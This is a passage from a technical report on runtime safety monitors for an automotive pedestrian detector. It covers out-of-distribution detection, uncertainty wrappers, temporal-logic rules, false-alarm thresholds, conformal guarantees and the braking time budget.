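
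where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the raw scores. It comes to about −10 in the first case and −3 in the second, and a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Neither score stores any training data, apart from a threshold, but the energy score needs the raw values, which a supplier may not deliver.

Neither is much use if the monitor sees only the final boxes, because a missed pedestrian has no box and so no score. A carmaker could ask its supplier to also deliver the candidate boxes that score below the detector's cut-off. A candidate that stays in the same place just below the cut-off for several frames is at least a reason to suspect a missed object, and sharing these boxes reveals little about how the network works.

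Other monitors record how the network behaves on its training data. One kind stores which neurons are active for each class and raises an alarm when a new frame produces a pattern unlike any it has stored. Another stores each neuron's lowest and highest values, which form a box in feature space, and raises an alarm when a value falls outside the box. Boxes are quick to check, but they don't capture how features vary together. If both features in the example above ranged from 2 to 8 in training, a single box would accept frame B. Outside-the-Box reduces this problem by grouping the training vectors and drawing a smaller box around each group. It caught the largest share of errors in the tests by Guérin and colleagues. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, also lists a tool with boxes of adjustable resolution and a method that combines boxes with Gaussian models.

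SelfChecker raises an alarm when the features in a network's inner layers indicate a different answer from the network's final one. Like the other methods in this group, it is meant to detect model errors and requires detailed access to the layers.

In an ensemble, engineers train several networks for the same task, usually from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If two of five networks detect a pedestrian and three do not, the disagreement is evidence of a possible miss. The supplier has to train and run all five networks. Because they share the same training data, they may also all miss the same person on an unlit street, in which case there is no disagreement to trigger a warning.

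### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper treats the network as a black box and estimates the probability that its current output is wrong. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the model's limits even under good conditions (model fit), poor input (data quality), and use outside the conditions for which engineers trained and validated the model (scope compliance). Kläs and Sembach built the wrapper on this distinction in 2019.

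*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how to estimate a network's uncertainty with a decision tree. A scope model compares signals such as the vehicle's GPS position with the boundaries of the intended use and estimates the probability that the car is outside them. A quality model measures factors that can occur within those boundaries, such as rain or a dirty lens. Rain, for instance, can be measured with a rain sensor or a small network trained to recognise it. The decision tree then groups situations with similar error rates, perhaps splitting them first into dry and wet, then into day and night. Engineers run the monitored network on labelled images that they didn't use to build the tree and count its errors in each group.

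The wrapper reports an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence, so groups with less data get higher limits for the same observed error rate. As in the coverage table, 300 independent examples without an error give a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. With 30 such examples from wet nights, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. The limit has a meaning the carmaker can explain, which the interviewees found lacking in the network's own confidence score.

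Keeping the two estimates separate also helps in choosing a reaction. The wipers may clear a wet lens within seconds, but a car that has left the city is outside the scope until it returns.

The wrapper's main weakness is that it assigns the same uncertainty to every frame in a group. It can show that wet nights are risky, but not which frame of a wet night contains the missed pedestrian, so it accounts for model errors on familiar input only on average. The estimates also jump at the borders between groups, and Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 m. To smooth such jumps, they tested five alternatives to the single tree, using a YOLOv3 pedestrian detector in the CARLA driving simulator. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret and took longer to compute. Distance is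 also a doubtful factor for the example car, since it is available only for pedestrians the car has detected.

Gerber and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Jöckel and Kläs, in which wrappers had advantages over ensembles, especially when training data were limited. Jöckel and Kläs both helped develop the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Comparison with another sensor

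A second sensor can reveal a pedestrian that the camera network missed, even in a familiar scene. The monitor projects each radar or lidar object into the camera image and checks for a matching bounding box from the network. If an object stays in the car's path for several frames and the network detects nothing there, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs the network's outputs and accurate calibration between the sensors, but no training data.

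Comparing the camera network's detections with radar is one of the few ways to catch an error that can't be detected from the network itself. But radar also returns echoes from posts, parked cars and metal covers in the road, so the monitor needs further rules to decide which unmatched objects matter. Adding a radar or lidar to the example car only for the monitor would be expensive. A second camera costs less, but rain, darkness and low sun affect both cameras.

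### Rules over successive outputs

A monitor can also check whether the network's outputs make sense over time. For the example car, one rule might be that once the tracker has confirmed a pedestrian, that person may not vanish within the next half second unless something hides them or they leave the image. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, makes this precise:

□ ( tracked(*p*) → □[1,15] ( detected(*p*) ∨ hidden(*p*) ∨ outside(*p*) ) )

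The sign □ means "always", → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". The numbers in brackets are frame counts, and 15 frames last half a second. The rule applies to every pedestrian *p*.

As written, a single missed frame breaks the rule. To tolerate brief gaps, engineers can replace detected(*p*) with "detected in at least one of the last three frames". The alarm then comes at the third missed frame in a row, a tenth of a second after the last detection.

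Signal temporal logic (STL), a common variant, also calculates by how much a rule holds or fails. Suppose a rule requires that a visible pedestrian always be detected with a score of at least 0.45, and the scores in four frames are 0.70, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.40. The margins are 0.25, 0.17, 0.03 and −0.05. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin, so the rule fails by 0.05. The shrinking margin gave some warning before the failure.

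Such rules need only the network's outputs and store nothing from the training data, so a carmaker can write them even if its supplier discloses little about the network. But checking a rule's conditions may depend on the same network. For example, if the car uses the network's detection of a parked van to decide that a pedestrian is hidden, a false detection of a van would suppress the alarm. Like any consistency check, the rule also can't catch a pedestrian whom the network never detects, because tracked(*p*) never holds.

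Ordinary STL works with a fixed list of signals, whereas the number of pedestrians changes from frame to frame. Researchers have therefore developed logics for perception whose formulas can refer to every object in view. One of these, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, also covers positions in two and three dimensions.

### Three temporal-logic papers from May 2026

Three papers from May 2026 address different limits of these rules. The first, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for a detector by replacing conditions such as detected(*p*) with distances between feature vectors. An engineer supplies reference images, and the condition holds when the current frame's vector is close enough to the vector of a reference image. In one example, a robot arm must always appear not to be holding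 an object, with a distance limit of 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the rule fails in the fourth, when the arm grasps the object. For the example car, the reference images could show glare from low sun on the windscreen, and a rule could limit how many consecutive frames may resemble them.

In a simulation of a simple steered vehicle with 100 trajectories, the method reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of events found, and 1 is perfect. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method averaged 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two other monitors that use feature vectors. On recordings of real robot arms, it reached 0.813, while a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reached 0.390. That model was small and dated from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about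 current ones. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test the method on road vehicles. They warn that it works poorly when the features don't separate the situations of interest. In one of five real episodes, two phases looked too similar, and the monitor got their order wrong.

Engineers normally have to retrain a monitor when its formula changes. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that instead estimates a set of reusable building blocks from images. For each of seven basic conditions, such as enough clearance in front, the network estimates the margin by which the condition held throughout each of five periods, and the margin by which it held at least once. These 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 values are enough to evaluate any "and" or "or" combination of the blocks without retraining. An alternative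 design in the paper, the rolling monitor, estimates only the seven current margins and stores the last 17 sets, or 119 values.

Because the estimates contain errors, Hoxha and colleagues use conformal prediction to calculate a safety margin, which they subtract from the estimates. They run the monitor on calibration episodes with known answers and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee from 1,000 episodes, they use the 901st error as the margin. The guarantee holds only if later drives resemble the calibration drives, so it is least reliable on unfamiliar roads, where a carmaker would most want it.

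A smaller subtraction lets the monitor confirm safety more often. At a simulated pedestrian crossroad, the rolling monitor subtracted less for rules over one time step (0.21 versus 0.33), but the monitor with 70 values subtracted far less for rules over 16 steps (0.56 versus 2.25). In 567 test scenarios recorded in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the monitor with 70 values subtracted less for both kinds of rule (0.81 versus 0.91 over one step, and 1.91 versus 2.94 over 16).

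The 90% guarantee averages over all time steps, nearly all of them safe, so it can hold even if the monitor often declares unsafe steps safe. One of the Waymo conditions was violated in about 4% of time steps, and the monitor with 70 values declared roughly 32% of those steps safe. With a stronger guarantee that covers whole episodes, the monitor made no such errors, but it confirmed only 52% of steps as safe instead of 85%. The Waymo test used real traffic, but the monitor received small bird's-eye drawings made from the recordings instead of images from a car's camera, so the test shows little about glare, rain or missed pedestrians.

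SENTIL, the third, handles rules about probabilities, such as "the probability of no collision over the next ten seconds must be at least 99%". In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) first fit a noise model to past sensor readings with known true values. For each new reading, the tool generates many possible true values, checks the rule on each and reports the share that satisfy it, with a confidence interval. Under the bound they use for planning, estimating a probability to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 74,000 samples. The interval they compute afterwards would reach that precision with only about 1,500 samples if the true probability is 99%.

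SENTIL ran with the Apollo driving software on a simulated 8.2 km drive in CARLA. At one crowded junction the car stayed within its fixed limits, but the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell to 94% because the pedestrians' paths were uncertain. The resulting alarm made the car slow down.

SENTIL is the only one of the three that ran in a road vehicle. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer costing about $55, it checked 60 rules 85 times a second during a two-hour, 87 km drive on public roads. It finished every cycle in time and reported 23 violations. The drive tested SENTIL's speed but not its accuracy, because Quansah and Bonnah don't compare the 23 alarms with what actually happened or count the violations that SENTIL missed. Its inputs included object detections, so it could not flag a pedestrian who was missing from them. The paper also gives inconsistent speed comparisons with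 *RTAMT* (2025), an established STL monitoring tool. On a set of five formulas, SENTIL is 14 to 31 times as fast according to the text, but 35 to 63 times as fast according to the table.

### Comparisons on driving data

The newest comparisons use large vision-language models, mostly to monitor the driving decision instead of the pedestrian detector. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) describes a monitor that labels a planned trajectory as safe or unsafe. It trains a small scoring function on the internal features of an existing vision-language model and calibrates the result on similar situations. On unseen scenarios in CARLA, it flagged 89.6% of the unsafe cases with Qwen and 88.4% with Cosmos. When prompted directly, without the added steps, the same models flagged only about 5% and 39%, respectively.

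A general vision-language model is not a usable monitor without further training, even though its features contain much of the necessary information. The trained scoring function cut the false alarm rate by 44 and 55 percentage points compared with a version that lacked it. That could still leave too many false alarms, since a rate that fell from 70% to 26%, for example, would interrupt about a quarter of safe driving. According to the paper, successive frames are correlated and the test scenarios differ from those used for calibration, both of which undermine the statistical guarantee.

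*Drive the Thoughts* (August 2026) concerns vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write out their reasoning and produce a trajectory. A second language model judges whether the reasoning and the trajectory agree. Four judges reached F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62 when they received only raw coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when the monitor described the trajectory in relation to the lanes. This check can miss perception errors, because a model that overlooks a pedestrian may write that the road is clear and then drive on, so its reasoning and trajectory agree.

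The broadest comparison of monitors for unfamiliar images is by Keser and colleagues (January 2025). They tested four foundation models, with five ways of summarising the features, against seven existing methods on 12 real and synthetic datasets. The reference data were street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German cities. The test images added lost cargo and other road hazards, artificially inserted objects, fog and changes of light. The foundation models with density estimates recognised unfamiliar images better than the existing methods.

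More usefully for a carmaker, Keser and colleagues then removed the images their monitor rejected and measured how well a separate network labelled the pixels of the rest. The network did better as the filter got stricter, so the rejected images were harder for it on average. The researchers describe the method as unsupervised, which is true of the density model, but they set the threshold using a few unfamiliar examples. A team that chooses these examples badly could get a very different rate of alarms on the road.

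Results from before 2025 are dated, because both the networks and the monitors have changed, but they show a problem that newer methods still have to overcome. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) complained that most researchers tested their monitors on one chosen scenario with one measure, and proposed a common framework. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) found that a monitor's performance rose almost linearly with that of the network it supervised, so a monitor of this kind helps least when the network is poor and monitoring is most needed.

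A later experiment showed the same pattern on driving data. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, used three networks trained on Cityscapes to assign each pixel to one of 19 classes. They applied the Mahalanobis distance to the 19 output values for each pixel, so the method needed no access to the inner layers. They tested whether the monitor could hold the error measure to 15% while accepting at least half of the pixels.

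| Test images | Error measure without monitor | Pixels accepted at 15% error | Separation of right and wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, unseen cities | 18–20% | 98–99% | 0.88–0.89 |
| KITTI-360 validation, Karlsruhe | 25–29% | 46–93% | 0.72–0.79 |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 31–47% | 0.01–43% | 0.61–0.69 |
| BDD100K, United States | 43–53% | 0.06–0.6% | 0.61–0.73 |

Each range covers the three networks. In the last column, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. In unseen Cityscapes cities, the monitor met the error limit while rejecting almost no pixels. On the American images, it could meet the limit only by rejecting more than 99% of the pixels. With one network, a stricter threshold increased the error on several datasets because the monitor removed correct pixels before incorrect ones.

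These results also favour the monitor, because Henriksson and colleagues adjusted the range of thresholds to each image to show the best the method could do. They say this is infeasible in a moving car. However, the datasets differ in camera position and labelling rules as well as location, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about labels. A carmaker that plans to sell the example car in a new country should test the monitor again there and not assume that it will detect the change.

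### Matching the method to the target and the supplier

For the example car, the carmaker can build a timer, image checks and the rule about vanishing pedestrians without its supplier's help. If it also obtains the training images, it can add foundation-model features to detect unfamiliar scenes. Access to the network's inner values is worth negotiating for mainly because it can help detect model errors, though it may not, as the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues showed. If the budget allows only one addition for missed pedestrians in familiar scenes, a second sensor seems the better choice because it doesn't rely on the camera network showing signs of failure.

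In the table, each column adds to what the column before it offers.

| Detection target | Supplier delivers only boxes and scores | Supplier also shares the training images | Supplier also opens raw scores and inner values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or degraded sensor | Image checks with limits from the carmaker's own tests | Image checks with limits from the training images | No further benefit expected |
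| Departure from the ODD | Position, speed and weather signals; the scope model of an uncertainty wrapper | Image features that show where ODD and data differ | No further benefit expected |
| Out-of-distribution input | Foundation-model features compared with the carmaker's own recordings, which may differ from the training data | Foundation-model features with a density model; an autoencoder | Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance in the network's own features |
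| Model error on familiar input | A second sensor; an uncertainty wrapper for average error rates | A second detector, trained on different images where possible | Energy scores, activation boxes or an ensemble, tested on this network's errors |
| Contradictory output | Temporal-logic rules over boxes and tracks | The same rules, with limits checked against labelled sequences | Rules that also use discarded candidate boxes |
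| Late or missing computation | A timer | A timer | A timer |

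## Setting thresholds and limits on false alarms

Most of these methods produce a score, such as a distance or a reconstruction error, and engineers have to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of what the monitor should detect, but it also interrupts the function with more false alarms. The choice depends on how many false alarms the function can tolerate, and a per-frame rate that looks small in a test can produce many of them at 30 frames a second.

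### Fitting a threshold on held-out images

Suppose the team for the example car wants its autoencoder to raise an alarm on no more than 1% of familiar frames. The team takes 10,000 familiar images that it kept out of training, computes a score for each, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 9,900th.

A threshold set from the training images would be too low. Training adjusts an autoencoder to reconstruct those images, so it reconstructs them more accurately than new images of the same streets. If 99% of the training images have a reconstruction error below 0.003 but only 92% of new images do, a threshold of 0.003 produces eight times as many false alarms as planned. Monitors that use features from the perception network have the same problem, because that network was trained on the same images.

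In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues set the limits for their out-of-distribution monitor by cutting off the most extreme values of four image properties in the training images. They give 1% as an example of how much to cut. Cutting 1% from both ends of all four properties would exclude at most about 8% of the training images, but the monitor rejected 19% of the test images. Part of the difference comes from the test set, which shows 79 other runways and includes images outside the ODD. The team had also set aside 1,458 images of five runways to validate the detector, splitting the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are too similar for a fair test. Trying the monitor on those validation images might have revealed the problem earlier.

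Borg and colleagues used 27,843 validation images to set the cut-off for SMIRK's pedestrian detector, choosing the score that gave 0.1% false detections per image. This method is sound because it starts from a limit in the requirements. But they set the autoencoder's threshold roughly where the number of rejected images equals the number of outliers in the validation set. That rule fixes how many images the monitor rejects but not which ones, and the result depends on how many outliers the developers happened to include. If the outliers were the cylinders, which make up 0.23% of the development images, there were only about 64 of them, probably from about four simulated crossings.

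### Unfamiliar inputs that nobody collected

Developers can control the false alarm rate using only familiar images, but they also use unfamiliar ones to find out what the monitor will catch. Early results were encouraging. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and few unfamiliar images passed in any of its test collections.

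In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) objected that tests with only two datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar, can give optimistic results. They proposed adding a third, so that developers tune the detector on one kind of unfamiliar image and test it on another. If the team for the example car tunes its monitor on images of lost cargo, testing it on more lost cargo gives little evidence of how it will respond to a child on a scooter. A car also has to use one threshold for whatever appears on the road, but benchmarks often set a separate one for each unfamiliar dataset, as *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out.

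The problem persists with newer detectors. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tuned several of them on different OOD datasets from a standard benchmark. Their results varied so much that the choice of tuning dataset could change how the detectors ranked.

Mondal and colleagues' alternative uses only the training data. They leave out a few randomly chosen categories, retrain the network on the rest, and tune the detector to recognise the omitted categories. They repeat this with other categories and average the results. The omitted images should be hard to tell from the rest because they come from the same collection. Mondal and colleagues conjecture that a detector that can recognise them will also recognise inputs that differ more from the training data.

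A pedestrian detector has only one category, so the example car's team would have to leave out types of scene instead, such as all images with snow, and the supplier would have to retrain the network each time. The benefit may also be small for a monitor with a single threshold, because Mondal and colleagues found a consistent advantage over simpler substitutes, such as images of random noise, only for detectors with many adjustable parameters.

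### From frames to hours

At 30 frames a second, the example car processes 108,000 frames an hour. A false alarm rate of 1% per frame means 1,080 false alarms an hour. The conventional threshold, which passes 95% of familiar images, would produce 5,400.

Reacting only after three alarms in a row reduces the number of false reactions. If frames were independent, three successive false alarms would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives about 0.1 an hour. The actual rate will be higher because frames are not independent. For example, low sun that triggers a false alarm in one frame is still there 33 ms later, when the next frame is captured.

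A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the probability that a false alarm continues into the next frame. The 1,080 false alarm frames then form 1,080 × (1 − *q*) separate episodes, and an episode lasts at least three frames with probability *q*². The number of episodes an hour that pass the three-frame rule is

1,080 × (1 − *q*) × *q*².

| Chance that a false alarm continues (*q*) | Separate episodes an hour | Episodes of three frames or more |
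|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent frames) | 1,069 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 540 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 108 | 87 |
| 0.99 | 10.8 | 10.6 |

The rule removes almost all isolated flickers, but it does little against causes that last a third of a second, the average length of an episode when *q* is 0.9. The team should estimate *q* from recorded drives before relying on the rule.

Waiting for three frames also takes about 100 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. Justified alarms must persist for three frames too. If the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting a dangerous condition in each frame, independently of the other frames, it raises an alarm in all of the first three frames only 73% of the time.

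It is therefore better to state the limit per hour of driving than per frame. At 30 frames per second, for example, one false alarm in ten hours is one in 1.08 million frames. If a test of *T* hours produces no false alarm, the rate is below about 3/*T* an hour with 95% confidence, so the team needs 30 hours without a false alarm to support a limit of one in ten hours. This calculation assumes that false alarms come at a constant average rate, and a test in dry daylight would not show the rate on wet nights.

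### Why most alarms may be unjustified

Even a good monitor can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, because the conditions it looks for are rare. Let *u* be the share of frames that are truly outside the trained conditions, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false alarm rate on all other frames. The share of alarms that are justified is

*du* / (*du* + *f*(1 − *u*)).

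Suppose one frame in 10,000 is outside the conditions the component was trained on, and the monitor catches 90% of these frames but raises false alarms on 1% of the others. At 30 frames per second, it raises about 10 justified alarms and 1,080 false ones an hour, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are justified. For half the alarms to be justified, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

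On a test set where half the images are unfamiliar, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be justified. A supplier could honestly report that figure and still deliver a monitor that drivers learn to ignore. A requirement on the share of justified alarms therefore has to include the condition's frequency in the test set. If the team doesn't know how common the condition is on the road, it can specify *d* and *f* separately, since neither depends directly on *u*.

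### What wrong rejections cost the function

If an alarm blocks braking, false alarms make the function ignore pedestrians that the detector found. Suppose the detector finds 95% of pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 3% of these correct detections. The function then responds to 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%, of pedestrians. Missed pedestrians rise from 5 in 100 to almost 8, an increase of more than half.

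One of the interviewees in 2022 warned about this fall in the true positive rate. He added that the second check is good for safety, which is true only if the main hazard is unnecessary braking.

The harm from wrongly rejecting pedestrians depends on whether the monitor keeps rejecting the same people. If it drops 3% of frames at random, the tracker can bridge the gaps and hardly any pedestrian loses protection. But emergency braking offers no protection to the few people a monitor rejects in frame after frame, as SMIRK's monitor did with the construction worker. A limit on wrong rejections should therefore apply to each important group of pedestrians and count people or encounters as well as frames.

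### What a confidence score has to mean

The question of which confidence score a classification needs also came up in the 2022 interviews. There is no general answer, because the same score means different things in different networks. SMIRK's detector reports boxes that score at least 0.448, and the runway detector uses a threshold of 0.695. Both are YOLO networks, but Borg and colleagues chose their threshold to limit false detections, while Dario and colleagues chose theirs to balance false detections against missed runways.

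A score is calibrated if it matches measured performance, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.80 are correct. This table uses hypothetical numbers to show how a detector's scores can be checked on held-out images.

| Score | Average score | Right by day | Right at night | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.60 | 0.53 | 480 of 800 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 54% |
| 0.60–0.75 | 0.68 | 1,120 of 1,600 (70%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 64% |
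| 0.75–0.90 | 0.83 | 2,720 of 3,200 (85%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 79% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 0.96 | 10,192 of 10,400 (98%) | 2,080 of 2,600 (80%) | 94% |

Overall, the scores look well calibrated, with differences of only one to four percentage points, but at night they are far too high. Suppose a team requires the function to rely on any detection that scores at least 0.75, because the team believes at least three quarters of such detections are right. This is true by day, but at night only 55% of the detections between 0.75 and 0.90 are right. The requirement should state the performance needed in each condition, and the designers should choose the score threshold that achieves it. After each retraining, the team has to count the correct detections again and may have to change the threshold.

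The count also depends on what the team accepts as a correct detection. Both projects compare the detector's box with the labelled box by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Borg and colleagues require a ratio of at least 0.5, while Dario and colleagues require at least 0.7. In one SMIRK image, the detector's box around a real pedestrian counts as a false detection because the ratio is 0.3, even though braking for that person would be correct. The labelled box is much larger, probably because of a single pixel below the visible arm.

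A calibration table contains only detections, so a network can have a perfect table and still miss half the pedestrians. A requirement on the confidence score can limit how often the function acts on a false detection, but a separate requirement must limit missed pedestrians.

### Measures for comparing monitors

Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of targets caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen normal frame. AUROC can be computed without first choosing a threshold, but most of the area comes from false alarm rates too high to be acceptable in any car.

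Suppose monitor A recognises 60% of unfamiliar frames without false alarms and does no better than chance on the rest. Its area is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Monitor B gives 5% of familiar frames a higher score than any unfamiliar one but ranks everything else correctly, so its area is 0.95. Although B has the larger area, A is the better choice for the example car, because B can't catch a single unfamiliar frame without also raising 5,400 false alarms an hour.

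The measured area can also be too high by chance if the test set is small. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) proposes corrected versions of this measure and another common one that account for the size of the test set.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, take a different approach and ask what the monitor changes for the system. They define three measures:

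- Safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety the system would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is how much less of its task the system completes because of the monitor.

In the simplest version, which treats every image separately, safety gain is the share of all images that the component gets wrong and the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share that the component gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the component gets right but the monitor rejects. The monitor's catch rate is the safety gain divided by the share of images the component gets wrong, and its false alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share the component gets right. The shares of all images given earlier for the runway experiment are safety gains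 and availability costs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* also uses these measures.

The fuller version follows the system over time, and the results can be very different. Guerin and colleagues used CARLA to simulate a car with pedestrian emergency braking. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car stops if the network reports a person in a critical area ahead. The monitor checks image contrast and whether bounding boxes stay consistent between frames, and any alarm stops the car. They ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare, rain and missing parts of the image.

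| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single frames, the monitor caught three quarters of the network's errors and wrongly rejected few images. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car and ended the run. The safety gains of 0.187 and 0.075 can't be compared directly because each row uses its own scale, but the shares of the hazard removed can.

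The 80% figure would not apply to ordinary driving, since most of the runs had disturbed images and the car never resumed after an alarm. The accident figures come from only about eight runs with a collision, and the monitor prevented four of those collisions. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which favours the monitor. But the experiment does show that good results on single frames can't replace a test of the whole function. Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual test, which is to run the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

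The safety gain can even be negative. In another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to choose an emergency landing area, and the monitor sometimes rejected a good one when no other safe area was available. The frame-based version can't show this because it counts a wrong rejection only as lost availability. The same applies to the example car when a false alarm blocks braking for a real pedestrian.

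### Statistical guarantees and their assumptions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 set thresholds with conformal prediction, the method Hoxha and colleagues used to calculate their safety margin. Kapoor and colleagues use it to guarantee that a monitor recognises a condition. For the example car, the condition could be glare from low sun, and the score could be the distance between the current frame and a reference image of glare. The team records 99 drives with glare and labels the frames. From each drive, it keeps only the largest distance among the glare frames, which belongs to the frame that is hardest to recognise. It sorts these 99 distances from smallest to largest and uses the 95th as the threshold.

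A new drive with glare brings the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, its largest distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. That distance therefore has at least a 95% probability of lying at or below the threshold, in which case the monitor recognises every glare frame in the drive. This guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score needs a threshold so high that the monitor reports glare almost everywhere. The guarantee covers only missed detections, so the team has to measure false alarms separately.

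*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, uses successful runs to set a threshold that changes over the course of a task. It guarantees a limit on the share of successful runs with any false alarm. A limit of 5% per run is far stricter than 5% per frame. With ten-minute drives as runs, at most one drive in 20 would have a false alarm, or roughly one every three hours. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches. The method also suits a robot repeating a task better than a car, because drives have no common sequence of steps.

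A guarantee against missed failures requires examples of failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) lets the user choose the permitted miss rate, where a miss is a failure without an early enough alert. With 50 unsafe simulated flights for each version of the monitor, the measured miss rate on new flights stayed below the chosen limit. But with *n* examples, this kind of conformal method can't give a useful guarantee below 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 2% for 50. To guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, a team would need at least 999 independent failures, which are hard to collect because a good pedestrian detector rarely fails.

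All three guarantees assume that calibration runs and later runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Successive frames of one drive don't meet this assumption, so the team has to count drives rather than frames. A new country, a new camera or a retrained network can also break it. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two ways to relax it. Robust conformal prediction allows conditions to change within a limit that engineers set in advance. Adaptive conformal prediction accommodates any change, with a slightly weaker guarantee, by adjusting to recent errors. The adaptive method works when the car predicts a vehicle's position and can measure it a moment later, but not when the network misses a pedestrian, because the car never learns of the error.

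Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all drives. If 90% of drives take place by day and the monitor succeeds in 99% of those but only 60% of night drives, it succeeds in 95% overall and meets a 95% guarantee. To obtain 95% at night, the team needs enough night drives to calibrate on those alone.

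## Setting the time limit, the computing budget and the vehicle's reaction

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if the alarm comes too late to act on. Under ISO 26262, the detection time (from the fault to the alarm) and the reaction time (from the alarm until the car reaches a safe state) must together fit within the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI).

### A time budget for the example car

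Suppose the network fails to report a pedestrian standing in the road. If the fault begins 4 seconds before impact, when the function should start examining the pedestrian, and the hazardous event is the collision, the FTTI is 4 seconds.

Braking uses up part of it. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, contains a formula for the case in which another vehicle cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid the collision if the time to collision is more than

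*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the closing speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 2.3 seconds to stop, but it covers only 16 m, which it would otherwise have covered in 1.16 seconds. In the budget below, the extra 0.35 seconds stands for the time the brakes take to respond. The computing times and the driver's 1.5 seconds are assumptions.

| Step | Car brakes by itself | Driver brakes after a warning |
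|---|---|---|
| Camera and network deliver a result | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Alarm persists for three frames | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Software decides and sends the command or warning | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Driver notices the warning and presses the pedal | none | 1.50 s |
| Brakes respond | 0.35 s | 0.35 s |
| Stopping distance, as driving time at 50 km/h | 1.16 s | 1.16 s |
| Total | 1.76 s | 3.26 s |
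| Left for the monitor to find evidence of the fault | 2.24 s | 0.74 s |

If the car brakes by itself, the monitor has about 67 frames in which to reach a decision, compared with 22 if the driver has to brake.

These margins shrink quickly in a city. If the pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead, impact is 1.80 seconds away. The monitor then has one frame to spare if the car brakes by itself, but a warning to the driver comes too late. At 20 m, the car can't stop in time and hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h, or about 22 km/h without the three-frame wait. The team should therefore calculate the budget for the shortest encounter in which the function is supposed to prevent a collision.

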